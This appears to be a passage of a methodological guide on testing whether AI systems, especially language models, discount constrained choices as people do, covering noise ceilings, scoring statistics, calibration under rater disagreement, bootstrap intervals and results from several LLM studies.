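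Sometimes people disagree because they have understood the question differently, which seems to have happened with the electric shocks. When Jern and colleagues grouped the 39 remaining students by how similar their rankings were, they found three sizeable groups. The average ranking of the first group, of 10 students, best fitted the mean utility of X (correlation 0.97). The average ranking of the second, of 13, best fitted the probability that X was the most tolerable shock (0.96). The third, of six, fitted neither measure well, and the other 10 students did not belong to any sizeable group. For candies, 32 of the 41 students fell into a single group. "Tolerance for X" can mean bearing X well or minding X less than the other shocks, so the overall average for shocks probably mixes answers to two questions. A tester who finds such a split should ask some raters to explain their answers and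 then reword the question.

Raters also agree more on some cases than on others. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore compares AI judges with human raters separately on items with high, partial and low human consensus. The same breakdown would show whether a system fails on cases where people agree or only on those where they don't.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect system would not match the average rating exactly, because a different group of raters would have given a slightly different average. The *noise ceiling* is the best score a system could reach given this variation.

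Estimating it usually starts with *split-half reliability*. The tester randomly divides the raters into two halves, averages each half's ratings of each case, and correlates the two sets of averages across cases. Since the result depends on the split, the tester repeats this many times and averages the correlations. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), for example, used 20 random splits of 25 people into groups of 12 and 13.

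Each half contains only half of the raters, so its averages are noisier than those of the full group. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r),

where r is the correlation between the halves. If r is 0.60, the reliability is 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75. This is the share of the variation in the average ratings that reflects real differences between cases. The ceiling on a system's correlation with those averages is the square root of that, or 0.87. A system that correlates at 0.78 has therefore reached 90 percent of the possible score.

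It is easy to confuse the reliability with its square root. *VIPBench* (2026), a benchmark about whether two recordings sound like the same person, has a reliability of 0.705 and correctly gives this as the ceiling for R², the square of the correlation. The ceiling for the correlation itself is the square root, 0.84. Someone who used 0.705 for both would wrongly conclude that a system correlating at 0.80 had beaten the ceiling.

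Adding raters raises the ceiling, quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images, and the estimated ceiling was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

A tester can estimate reliability even from published averages, without the individual answers. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) gives a formula for this:

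reliability = (V − average of SD²/n) / V,

where V is the variance of the average ratings across cases, SD is the standard deviation of the ratings of one case, and n is the number of raters. Applied to the rankings that Jern and colleagues published, it gives a reliability of about 0.99 for candies and 0.98 for shocks, and both ceilings are at least 0.99. Too few raters therefore can't explain why the model correlated with the shock rankings at only 0.90. A new sample of similar students would have produced nearly the same average, even though it combined groups that judged by different criteria. A high ceiling means that the average is stable, and raters can still disagree a great deal.

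A second, lower benchmark is how well a typical rater predicts the average of the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) treats this as human-level performance and estimates a separate, stricter ceiling for an ideal model with no rater noise. The average has to exclude the rater being tested, because including them makes their predictions look more accurate. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) calculates the benchmark with and without the rater in the average, for groups of ten people, which gives an upper and a lower bound. A system can beat the typical rater without understanding people better than they understand each other, because its answers do not contain one person's quirks. The candy model beat the typical student, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.90.

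The ceiling depends on the cases as well as the raters. One group of recordings in *VIPBench* had about 37 judgments per pair but low reliability, because nearly all the pairs got similar ratings. A discounting test is more likely to have a misleadingly high ceiling. Mixing obviously free choices with cases that obviously had only one option will spread out the ratings and raise the ceiling, even if raters hardly agree on the cases in between. The tester should therefore also calculate a ceiling for the partly constrained cases alone.

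Discounts have a lower ceiling than the ratings they come from, because subtracting the constrained average from the free one combines their noise and removes much of the real variation they share. Suppose both averages have a reliability of 0.90, vary equally across cases and correlate with each other at 0.70. If different people rated the two versions, the reliability of the difference is (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67, so the ceiling, which is the square root of reliability, falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Calculating split-half reliability on the differences themselves is safer. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) does this for changes in language models' answers when irrelevant text is added to a question.

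### Who the raters are

Most raters so far were university students or people recruited online, and others may not discount by the same amount. In 2002, Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama had American and Japanese students read an essay on the death penalty whose writer had been assigned a side. On a 15-point scale, the Americans rated writers told to support the death penalty 7.5 points more favourable to it than writers told to oppose it. The gap was 2.3 points for the Japanese students.

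*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,197 people at sites around the world and found a gap of 6.5 points. The gap was 1.81 standard deviations in samples from countries that were more Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and 1.84 in samples from countries that were less so. It was statistically significant in every sample.

This is strong evidence that people in many places infer attitudes from constrained behaviour, but weaker evidence that they do so to the same degree. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, note that 39 percent of the project's participants were in the United States and that the sites elsewhere were mostly universities. Their simulations suggest that the project had little power to detect cultural differences. Re-analysing the data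 with finer measures of culture did not substantially change the conclusions, but better measures can't make up for a lack of variety in the samples. The experiment also had no essays written by choice, so it can't provide a discount fraction for any country.

Ratings may also differ between groups within a country. Nalipay (2017), summarizing earlier research, reports that the correspondence bias is weaker in the general American population than among college students. If so, students discount less than the public does, and scoring a system against students' ratings would penalize it for discounting as much as most people do.

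## Choosing the statistic: order, size and spread

A tester needs a statistic to summarize how well a system's answers match reference judgments on the same cases. The usual statistics can rank two systems differently, and some give a perfect score to a system that discounts half as much as it should.

In four versions of Maya's lunch, the reference judgment that she prefers lentil is 0.90 after a free choice, 0.80 under mild pressure, 0.60 under strong pressure and 0.50 when lentil was the only option. The baseline is also 0.50. Three invented systems judge the same versions.

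| Version | Reference | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mild pressure | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Strong pressure | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Only option | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

System A is right about the free choice but discounts half as much as it should. System B discounts by the right amounts, but all its answers are 0.10 too low, including its baseline of 0.40. System C puts the two kinds of pressure in the wrong order.

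### The same answers under different statistics

The *mean absolute error* is the average distance between a system's answers and the reference, ignoring direction. It is 0.10 for all three systems, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the answers, plotted against the reference, follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. Adding 0.10 to every answer or halving all the differences between answers leaves the correlation unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the line's height or how steeply it rises. The *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on order.

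*Lin's concordance coefficient* measures how close the points lie to one particular line, on which the answer equals the reference:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of answers + variance of reference + (difference in means)²).

For System A, the covariance is 0.0125, the variances are 0.00625 and 0.025, and the means differ by 0.10. The concordance is therefore 0.025 / 0.04125 = 0.61.

The *slope on the reference* is the covariance divided by the variance of the reference. It gives the average change in the system's answer when the reference rises by one unit.

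| Statistic | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Slope on the reference | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average discount fraction (reference 0.67) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both correlations are perfect for System A. Its concordance is low and almost the same as System C's, so a tester who saw only that number could not tell whether the system discounted too little or mixed up the cases. The slope and the discount fraction are both half what they should be, which shows that the system discounted too little.

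However, the slope should be read alongside the correlation, because a low slope can come from answers that are too close together or from answers in the wrong order. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. This gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for System A and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for System C.

These differences matter with real data too. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, found that correlations tended to look slightly better than measures of exact agreement. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues had language models predict how well individual South Koreans could tell true claims about COVID-19 from false ones. A fine-tuned model had the highest correlation with people's actual scores, at 0.37 against 0.31 for a model that answered one question at a time. But the second model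 had the smaller absolute error, 0.58 against 0.61.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found models that resemble System A. They compared the change in a model's log odds after it read some evidence with the change Bayes' rule required, given the model's own probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two changes had a correlation of 0.74, but the slope was only 0.46. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives 0.62, so the model's changes were too small even after allowing for scatter. The slope was below 1 for every model they tested, though all had at most about 15 billion parameters and had only been pretrained.

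A noisy reference also flattens the slope. If the average human ratings have a reliability of 0.75, even a perfect system will have a slope of about 0.75 and seem to discount too little. The tester can divide the slope by the reliability or collect more ratings.

The slope also depends on the scale. In log odds, System A's slope is 0.62 instead of 0.5 and System B's is 0.82 instead of 1, because a constant gap in probability is not a constant gap in log odds. The tester should therefore choose the scale before seeing any answers. Log odds can help separate two faults that a single slope would mix. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports a regression of people's log odds after each clue on their previous log odds and on the clue. People drifted back towards even chances between clues but reacted too strongly to the informative ones.

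### Scoring the discount itself

The statistics so far treat the free and constrained versions of a scenario as separate cases. In a test with many scenarios, this can hide a complete failure to discount. Suppose the right judgments after a free choice are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 in three scenarios, and slight pressure should lower each by 0.05. A system that ignores the pressure gives 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 both times. Its correlation with the reference over the six cases is still 0.99 and its slope is 0.98, because the scenarios differ from one another much more than the two versions of each scenario do.

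Testers can avoid this by scoring the *discount*, which is the judgment after the free choice minus the judgment after the constrained choice in the same scenario. Here the right discount is 0.05, and the system's is always 0.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that a model's accuracy on individual responses can be a poor guide to its accuracy on treatment effects. Li and Ji had three language models predict the responses of 59,508 people in 62 countries to 11 interventions about climate change. An intervention's effect, like a discount, is a difference between two conditions. On individual responses, the language models were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, not much worse than two simple regression models, which were off by 23 to 24. On the effects, the language models were off by about 9 points and the regression models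 by about 4. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a rank correlation of only 0.10. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the smallest error on individual responses, the error on the effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

Subtracting the reference discount from the system's discount gives a *signed error*, which is negative for under-discounting and positive for over-discounting.

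| Constraint | Reference discount | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pressure | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Strong pressure | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Only option | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

System B now gets a perfect score, as it should in a test of discounting. Its low answers are a separate problem, measured by the error on the free version. System C's errors cancel out in the average, so the tester also needs the mean absolute error of the discounts, which is 0.13 for both A and C. When the reference is a band, the error is again the distance to the nearest edge.

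Raw discounts still depend on where a system starts. One that answers 0.60 after the free choice can't lower its judgment by 0.30 without going well below the baseline. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) proves a similar limit for forecasts that improve steadily as the forecaster gets more evidence. With four levels of evidence, the slope can be at most 0.4 times the distance between the first forecast and the truth, so a forecaster who starts nearly right can't have a steep slope. Jenkins and Cardei recommend also reporting the change as a fraction of the largest possible change. Education researchers do this for test scores and call the result *normalized gain*.

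The discount fraction is the same kind of measure. To stop a few tiny denominators from dominating it, the tester can divide the total discount across all cases by the total distance from the free judgments to the baselines. System A's discounts total 0.40 out of a possible 1.20, or 0.33. The tester should measure each system's distances from its own baseline, which is 0.40 for System B.

### When ignoring the constraint is close enough

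Systems can also exaggerate effects. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2023-era work in which OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 US survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed 156 of these predictions and found a correlation of 0.81, but a mean squared error only 10 percent lower than if GPT-4 had predicted no effect every time. Correlation can be high when error is large because a system that doubles every effect correlates perfectly with the real effects, yet has the same error as one that always predicts zero.

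The same comparison is useful when a tester wants to claim that a system discounts about as much as people do. The usual method is an *equivalence test*, which the system passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for its error lies within a margin that the tester chose in advance. Shao and colleagues used a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and GPT-4 passed for 58 of the 156 effects. A prediction of zero would have passed for 42 of those 58.

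In Maya's case, suppose 144 people rate each version and their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20. The 90 percent interval for the human discount under mild pressure then runs from about 0.06 to 0.14. With a margin of 0.15, a system that ignored the pressure would pass. Under strong pressure, the interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.34, and the same system would fail. The tester can do this check before running any system, and should not count a pass as evidence of discounting if a discount of zero would also pass.

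### Confidence intervals for new scenarios

A tester usually wants to know how a system would do on new scenarios with new raters. The *bootstrap* estimates how much the statistic would vary from one such sample to another. A computer draws scenarios at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, then draws raters in the same way within each scenario. It recalculates the statistic and repeats the process thousands of times. The range covered by the middle 95 percent of the results is the 95 percent confidence interval.

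Each resample must keep the versions of a scenario together. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) explains that resampling related observations separately treats them as independent and makes the interval too narrow. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a study of image recognition, has a suitable procedure, which takes the differences within pairs first and then resamples both the categories and the images within them. If the same people rated many scenarios, the tester should resample people and keep all of each person's ratings together, which preserves that person's rating habits.

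Resampling only the raters can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a test has 50 scenarios with 20 raters for each version, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20. Suppose too that the system's true discount error varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.15. If its average error is −0.04, resampling only raters gives an interval from about −0.06 to −0.02, which seems to prove under-discounting. Resampling scenarios too gives an interval from about −0.09 to 0.01, so the next 50 scenarios might show no under-discounting.

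Scores can vary far more between scenarios than between systems. In the main test by Jenkins and Cardei, with 40 questions and seven language models, differences between questions accounted for 85.2 percent of the variation in the final forecasts' scores, and differences between models for 0.5 percent. Having similar questions in a test reduces the evidence further. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks on a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The benchmark was too small to separate five or six of the nine pairs once similarities within subjects were taken into account. Thirty variations on Maya's canteen should therefore count as one group, and the computer should resample whole groups.

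Sometimes a tester only wants to know how much a system's answers vary when it judges the same fixed set of cases again. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026) reports intervals that reflect only this variation and notes that they don't apply to new sites. The bootstrap slightly understates the variation when there are only 10 or 20 answers per case, so the researchers multiplied the deviations by √(n / (n − 1)), which widens them by about 5 percent for 10 answers.

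Bootstrap intervals for concordance coefficients need particular care. In simulations in *Fiducial Confidence Intervals for Agreement Measures Among Raters* (2025), 95 percent bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 90.5 to 93.5 percent of the time in several settings.

### Comparing whole distributions

All these statistics use one reference value per case, which can hide disagreement among raters. In the earlier example, half the raters answered 0.9 for Maya's choice under pressure and half answered 0.5.

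The *Wasserstein distance*, also called the earth mover's distance, is the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If both sets have the same number of answers, the tester sorts each set, pairs the answers in order and averages the gaps within the pairs. In that split, a system that always answers 0.7 matches the average but is 0.2 away from every rater, so its distance is 0.20.

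The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares the probability that each distribution gives to each possible answer. If P and Q are the distributions and M is their average, then

divergence = ½ × sum of P ln(P / M) + ½ × sum of Q ln(Q / M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2 (about 0.69) when they have no answers in common. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, so testers should specify which one they used.

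| System's answers | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Half 0.90, half 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.85, half 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Always 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Always 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the last three systems the same score, though the second system is nearly right and the fourth is far off. Sorting the answers into wide bins helps, but the score then depends on where the bins begin and end. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones. In a discounting test, ratings from 0 to 100 are ordered, while explanations such as "she likes lentil", "she was being polite" and "she misread the sign" are unordered.

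*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the Wasserstein distance depends on the gaps between categories, and on a verbal scale the step from "unlikely" to "possible" may not equal the step from "possible" to "likely". Numerical probabilities largely avoid this problem.

*Total variation distance* is a simpler alternative for unordered answers. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each answer, which is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses it and the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how human judgments change between a text and a picture version of the same item. A tester could compare the free and constrained versions in the same way, but a distance has no sign, so it can't show whether the judgments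 moved up or down.

Comparing only the amount of disagreement misses which way the majority leans. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that the variance is the same when 20 percent of raters say yes as when 80 percent do.

Small samples make distributions look further apart than they are, because two samples from the same population almost never match exactly. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) corrects the Wasserstein distance for this by pooling the two samples, splitting the pool at random 999 times and subtracting the average distance between the random halves. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing similar numbers of human and model answers. It also helps to report how far apart two groups of people are. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the total variation distance between two groups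 of human annotators was 0.45, and a randomized baseline was 0.75 from the humans. With these for comparison, the distances from human labels of 0.57 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for a group of models combined look better than they do alone.

### Calibration when people disagree

A system is *calibrated* if events it rates 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. To compute it, the tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

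Calibration error requires a correct answer for each case, and researchers often use the majority vote of human raters. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show why that fails in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. Suppose 70 of 100 raters say yes in every case, and a system matches them by giving yes a probability of 0.70. Because the majority answer is always yes, the system is right 100 percent of the time with 70 percent confidence. Its calibration error is therefore 0.30, while a system that gave yes a probability of 1 would have an error of 0.

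Baan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from another. An oracle that predicted the exact share of votes for each answer had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an early language model. They then applied *temperature scaling* to RoBERTa, dividing its internal scores by a constant so that its confidence better matched its accuracy. Its calibration error fell to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer individual predictions matched them almost exactly.

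Three proposed replacements compare predictions with the raters' votes case by case. The total variation distance compares the whole distribution of answers. The second compares only *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the answers, and the third checks only whether the answers are in the same order of popularity.

Later work confirms that correcting a model towards the majority label can make it match the raters' labels less well. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial example in which one group of cases had a 70–30 split. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against the majority label from 3.25 to 1.11 percent. But the error rose from 6.26 to 9.64 percent when measured against labels drawn at random from the raters' distribution. Fitting the correction to individual raters' labels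 avoids this, and a single label per case was enough in their experiments.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used five human labels of online bullying severity for each comment. In examples with split labels, a baseline with temperature scaling still put most of its probability on one label, while a model that had learned from the full distributions followed the split.

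Even the full distribution of yes-or-no votes can mislead a tester who is scoring discounting. As with the votes on the cafe and the donut shop, a vote share measures how much raters agree, not how strongly they believe the answer. The tester should therefore compare the system's probabilities with probabilities given by the raters.

### Scoring against known preferences

With simulated choosers, the tester can also score a system against the preferences assigned to them. Suppose the reference judgments are exactly right in the simulation, so that 60 percent of the choosers who pick lentil under strong pressure prefer it, and the shares in the other versions also match their reference judgments.

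The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the chooser prefers lentil and 0 otherwise. The *log score* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the system gave to the true answer. Lower is better for both scores. Both are also *strictly proper*, which means that only the true probability has the best expected score.

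Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule when the truth is only 0 or 1. If 70 percent of choosers prefer lentil, an answer of 0.70 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while an answer of 1.00 has one of only 0.30. The Brier score correctly ranks 0.70 as the better answer, with an expected score of 0.21 compared with 0.30 for 1.00.

The next table gives the expected scores when all four versions are equally common.

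| System | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0.185 | 0.548 |
| System B | 0.195 | 0.574 |
| System A | 0.201 | 0.585 |
| System C | 0.205 | 0.597 |
| Always answers 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.611 |

The scores are close together because individual choosers are hard to predict even for the ideal observer. A tester would need about 470 simulated choosers to have an 80 percent chance of showing that System A does worse than the ideal. System A's Brier score is 0.016 higher than the ideal observer's, and this difference is exactly its mean squared error against the reference. A tester who can calculate the reference can therefore skip the sampling and compare the probabilities directly.

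The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A single answer of 0 for something true makes the score infinite, so the tester must decide in advance how to treat answers of 0 and 1, for example replacing them with 0.01 and 0.99.

A *calibration curve* shows what kind of mistake a system makes. The tester groups choosers by the system's answer and plots the share in each group who prefer lentil. When System A answers 0.90, 90 percent prefer lentil, but when it answers 0.70, only 50 percent do. Its curve falls further below the diagonal as its answers get lower, which indicates under-discounting. System B's curve is 0.10 above the diagonal throughout. System C's curve falls between answers of 0.60 and 0.80, where it should rise, but a bin wide enough to combine those answers hides this because the two errors cancel.

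The system that always answers 0.70 has a perfect calibration curve overall, because 70 percent of all the choosers prefer lentil, but it doesn't discount at all. The tester should therefore draw a separate curve for each kind and strength of constraint. These curves would show that the system's answer is 0.20 too low after free choices and 0.20 too high when only one option was available.

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, adapts calibration error to cases where the reference is a probability. SMECE compares each bin's average prediction with the average reference probability instead of the share of positive outcomes, so an observer who gives the exact posterior scores 0 at any sample size. Leznik reports that when the reference was the posterior rounded to yes or no, the same observer's calibration error stayed at 0.115 however large the sample. A tester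 should therefore never turn a posterior of 0.60 into the label "prefers lentil". Sampled outcomes don't have this problem, because a perfect observer's error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

### Why rescaling hides the error

Researchers often rescale a model's answers before comparing them with human ratings. They may fit a straight line, stretch both sets of answers to run from 0 to 1, or convert both to standard deviations from the mean. In a test of discounting, this can remove the error the tester is looking for. If the tester doubles System A's answers and subtracts 0.90, they become 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, which match the human ratings exactly. Reporting only how closely the data follow a fitted line has the same effect.

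Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions had 10 percent less squared error than predicting no effect. When they rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction rose to 66 percent. The predictions therefore contained useful information about which effects were larger, but the 66 percent figure does not measure the accuracy of the sizes GPT-4 originally gave.

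Rescaling is legitimate when it only converts units by a rule fixed in advance. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) converts scores from a 0-to-1 scale to the 1-to-5 scale its human raters used. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) links the ends of a model's probability scale to unanimous human judgments and assumes a straight line between them. Neither rule depends on how well the answers match.

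A tester may also adjust for differences in how severely human raters score. In *L2-Bench* (2026), these differences accounted for 27 to 33 percent of the variation in ratings. Subtracting each rater's average rating is safe if all raters saw a similar mix of free and constrained cases. Otherwise, a rater who saw mostly constrained choices would look severe even if their ratings were correct.

If a company always stretches its model's probabilities before using them, that correction is part of the system under test, and the tester should score the stretched answers, provided the company fitted the correction on other data. Fitting it on unrelated questions, such as weather forecasts, can also help explain a fault. If the correction then repairs System A, the model probably gives probabilities that are too close together on every subject. If not, the problem is more likely to be specific to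 discounting. In either case, the tester should also publish the score for the raw answers.

### What to report

The main results should come from raw answers, with confidence intervals computed by resampling scenarios and raters. A few numbers are enough to give each of the three systems a different profile.

| Number to report | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error after free choices | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
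| Discount fraction (reference 0.67) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average signed error of the discounts | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error of the discounts | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Slope of the discounts on the reference discounts | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Spearman correlation of the discounts | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The tester should report these separately for limited options, missing information and pressure, and give the correlation alongside its noise ceiling. If the reference comes from human raters, the tester should also report the Wasserstein distance, alongside the distance between two groups of raters. If the choosers are simulated, the tester should instead report the system's Brier score minus the ideal observer's.

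## Testing language models: how answers are obtained and what was found

All of these statistics need a number from the language model. To get one, the tester can ask the model to state a probability, to pick the stronger of two pieces of evidence, or to answer the same question many times. With more access, the tester can read the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, or look for its beliefs in its internal activity. These methods can give different answers for the same model, so every result below applies to a specific method as well as a specific model. Most of the studies tested something close to graded discounting, such as ranking choices or explaining away, rather than the size of the discount.

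### Comparing choices in pairs

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in April and May 2024 on the 47 choices that students had ranked for Jern and colleagues. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so the researchers showed every model two choices at a time, covering all 1,081 pairs, and asked which one more strongly suggested that the chooser liked X. An answer's position in the prompt tends to bias models, so the researchers shuffled the order of the choices, the bags and the candies. A choice earned one point for each pair it won and half a point for a tie, and the totals gave the ranking. The researchers ran most models through all the pairs 43 times for candies and 42 times for shocks,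 to match the number of students, but ran Claude 3 Opus only five times because of the cost.

The table gives GPT-4o's correlations, with and without an instruction to reason in writing before answering. "Full calculation" is the better-fitting of the two readouts, mean utility and the probability that X is the favourite.

| Items | Answer | People | Full calculation | Surprise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
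| Candies | After written reasoning | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Candies | Immediate | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Shocks | After written reasoning | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Shocks | Immediate | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

With written reasoning, GPT-4o came closer to the students' average ranking than a typical student did (0.90 for candies and 0.76 for shocks). The comparison slightly favors GPT-4o because its ranking combined more than 40 runs, while each student ranked the cards once. For shocks, its ranking was closer to people's than to the calculated one, so its score depends on which of the two the tester uses as the reference.

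GPT-4o's immediate answers about candies fitted surprise better than the full calculation, as did those of three of the other four models. Surprise is a shortcut that treats an improbable choice as strong evidence of a preference for X, even when every bag contained X. A model that relied on it would fail to discount some choices that should be discounted completely. The correlations don't prove that GPT-4o did this, but a tester could check by comparing its answers when the options are a bag of X and A or a bag of X and B with its answers when the options are X or A.

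Even a correlation of 0.97 does not test how much a system discounts. In the small candy example, the mean utility of X should be 1.56 after a choice from three separate bags, 1.51 after a choice from two and 1.40 when X was the only option. A system that estimated 1.560, 1.559 and 1.558 would produce the same result in every pairwise comparison, but its discount fraction for the forced choice would be about 0.01 instead of the correct value of 1.

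Liu and colleagues also discouraged ties to detect small differences. This works for most pairs, but a model told to avoid ties has to report a difference even when there is none, such as between a choice from a single bag and a choice where every bag contained X.

The models' training data may have included the original experiment. The researchers argue that the paired format and the shuffling kept this from helping. Their argument is convincing for a memorised ranking, but less so for a memorised explanation of which choices are informative.

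The same paper also tests the other direction, predicting choices from what is on offer, with 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing about which gamble a person would take, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. The right discount depends on how often choosers slip. For a bag with X and A taken over a bag with B, it is 0.70 at the noise level of the small example and 0.92 if nobody ever slips, so a model that expects near-perfect choosers will tend to discount that choice too much. Liu and colleagues also asked for the proportion of people who would take each gamble, and the correlation with expected value fell only slightly. This suggests that the high correlation is not just a result of asking for a single prediction, which a model could answer with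 the likelier gamble even if it expected many slips.

### Asking for a number

In a series of papers on two-cause problems, models gave their answers as numbers from 0 to 100. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, began with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini-Pro. They posed the same 11 problems about each of three stories, set in sociology, economics and meteorology. In the sociology story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The prompt states which of these are present in a society, and the model estimates how likely another one is.

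GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the 48 undergraduates who had answered the same problems. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro instead treated the presence of one cause as a sign that the other was present too. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) then tested a larger set of models, including the GPT-5 family. Of 30 models and settings, 27 explained away, and 24 of those did so more strongly than the students.

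These counts use an index that measures how much the probability of one cause, given the effect, drops when the other cause is present rather than absent. Dettki and colleagues (2026) put the students' index at about 0.1, but Dettki's earlier paper gives −0.00 in one place and 0.09 in another. The larger value fits the counts better, because if the students had scored 0, all 27 models with a positive index would have scored higher than them, not 24. The difference matters because a value of 0 would mean that people don't discount at all, rather than weakly.

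Neither value shows who was right, because the problems leave out base rates. They also don't specify how reliably the causes work or whether anything else could produce the effect. Dettki and colleagues modelled the answers with a formula that includes such unmentioned causes:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂),

leaving out the bracket for any cause that is absent. Here b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect, and m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each stated cause does. The next table shows what a perfect reasoner would answer under three sets of assumptions, if each cause is present half the time and both have the same strength m.

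| b | m | Cause 1, if cause 2 is absent | Cause 1, if cause 2 is present | Index | Discount fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

Someone who assumes that many other things could raise mobility should score about as low as the students did. When the researchers fitted the formula to the answers, most models appeared to treat the stated causes as nearly sufficient and everything else as unimportant, with Gemini 2.5 Pro close to the extreme. The students gave more weight to unmentioned causes. The prompts didn't tell the models whether to consider such causes, so both readings are legitimate.

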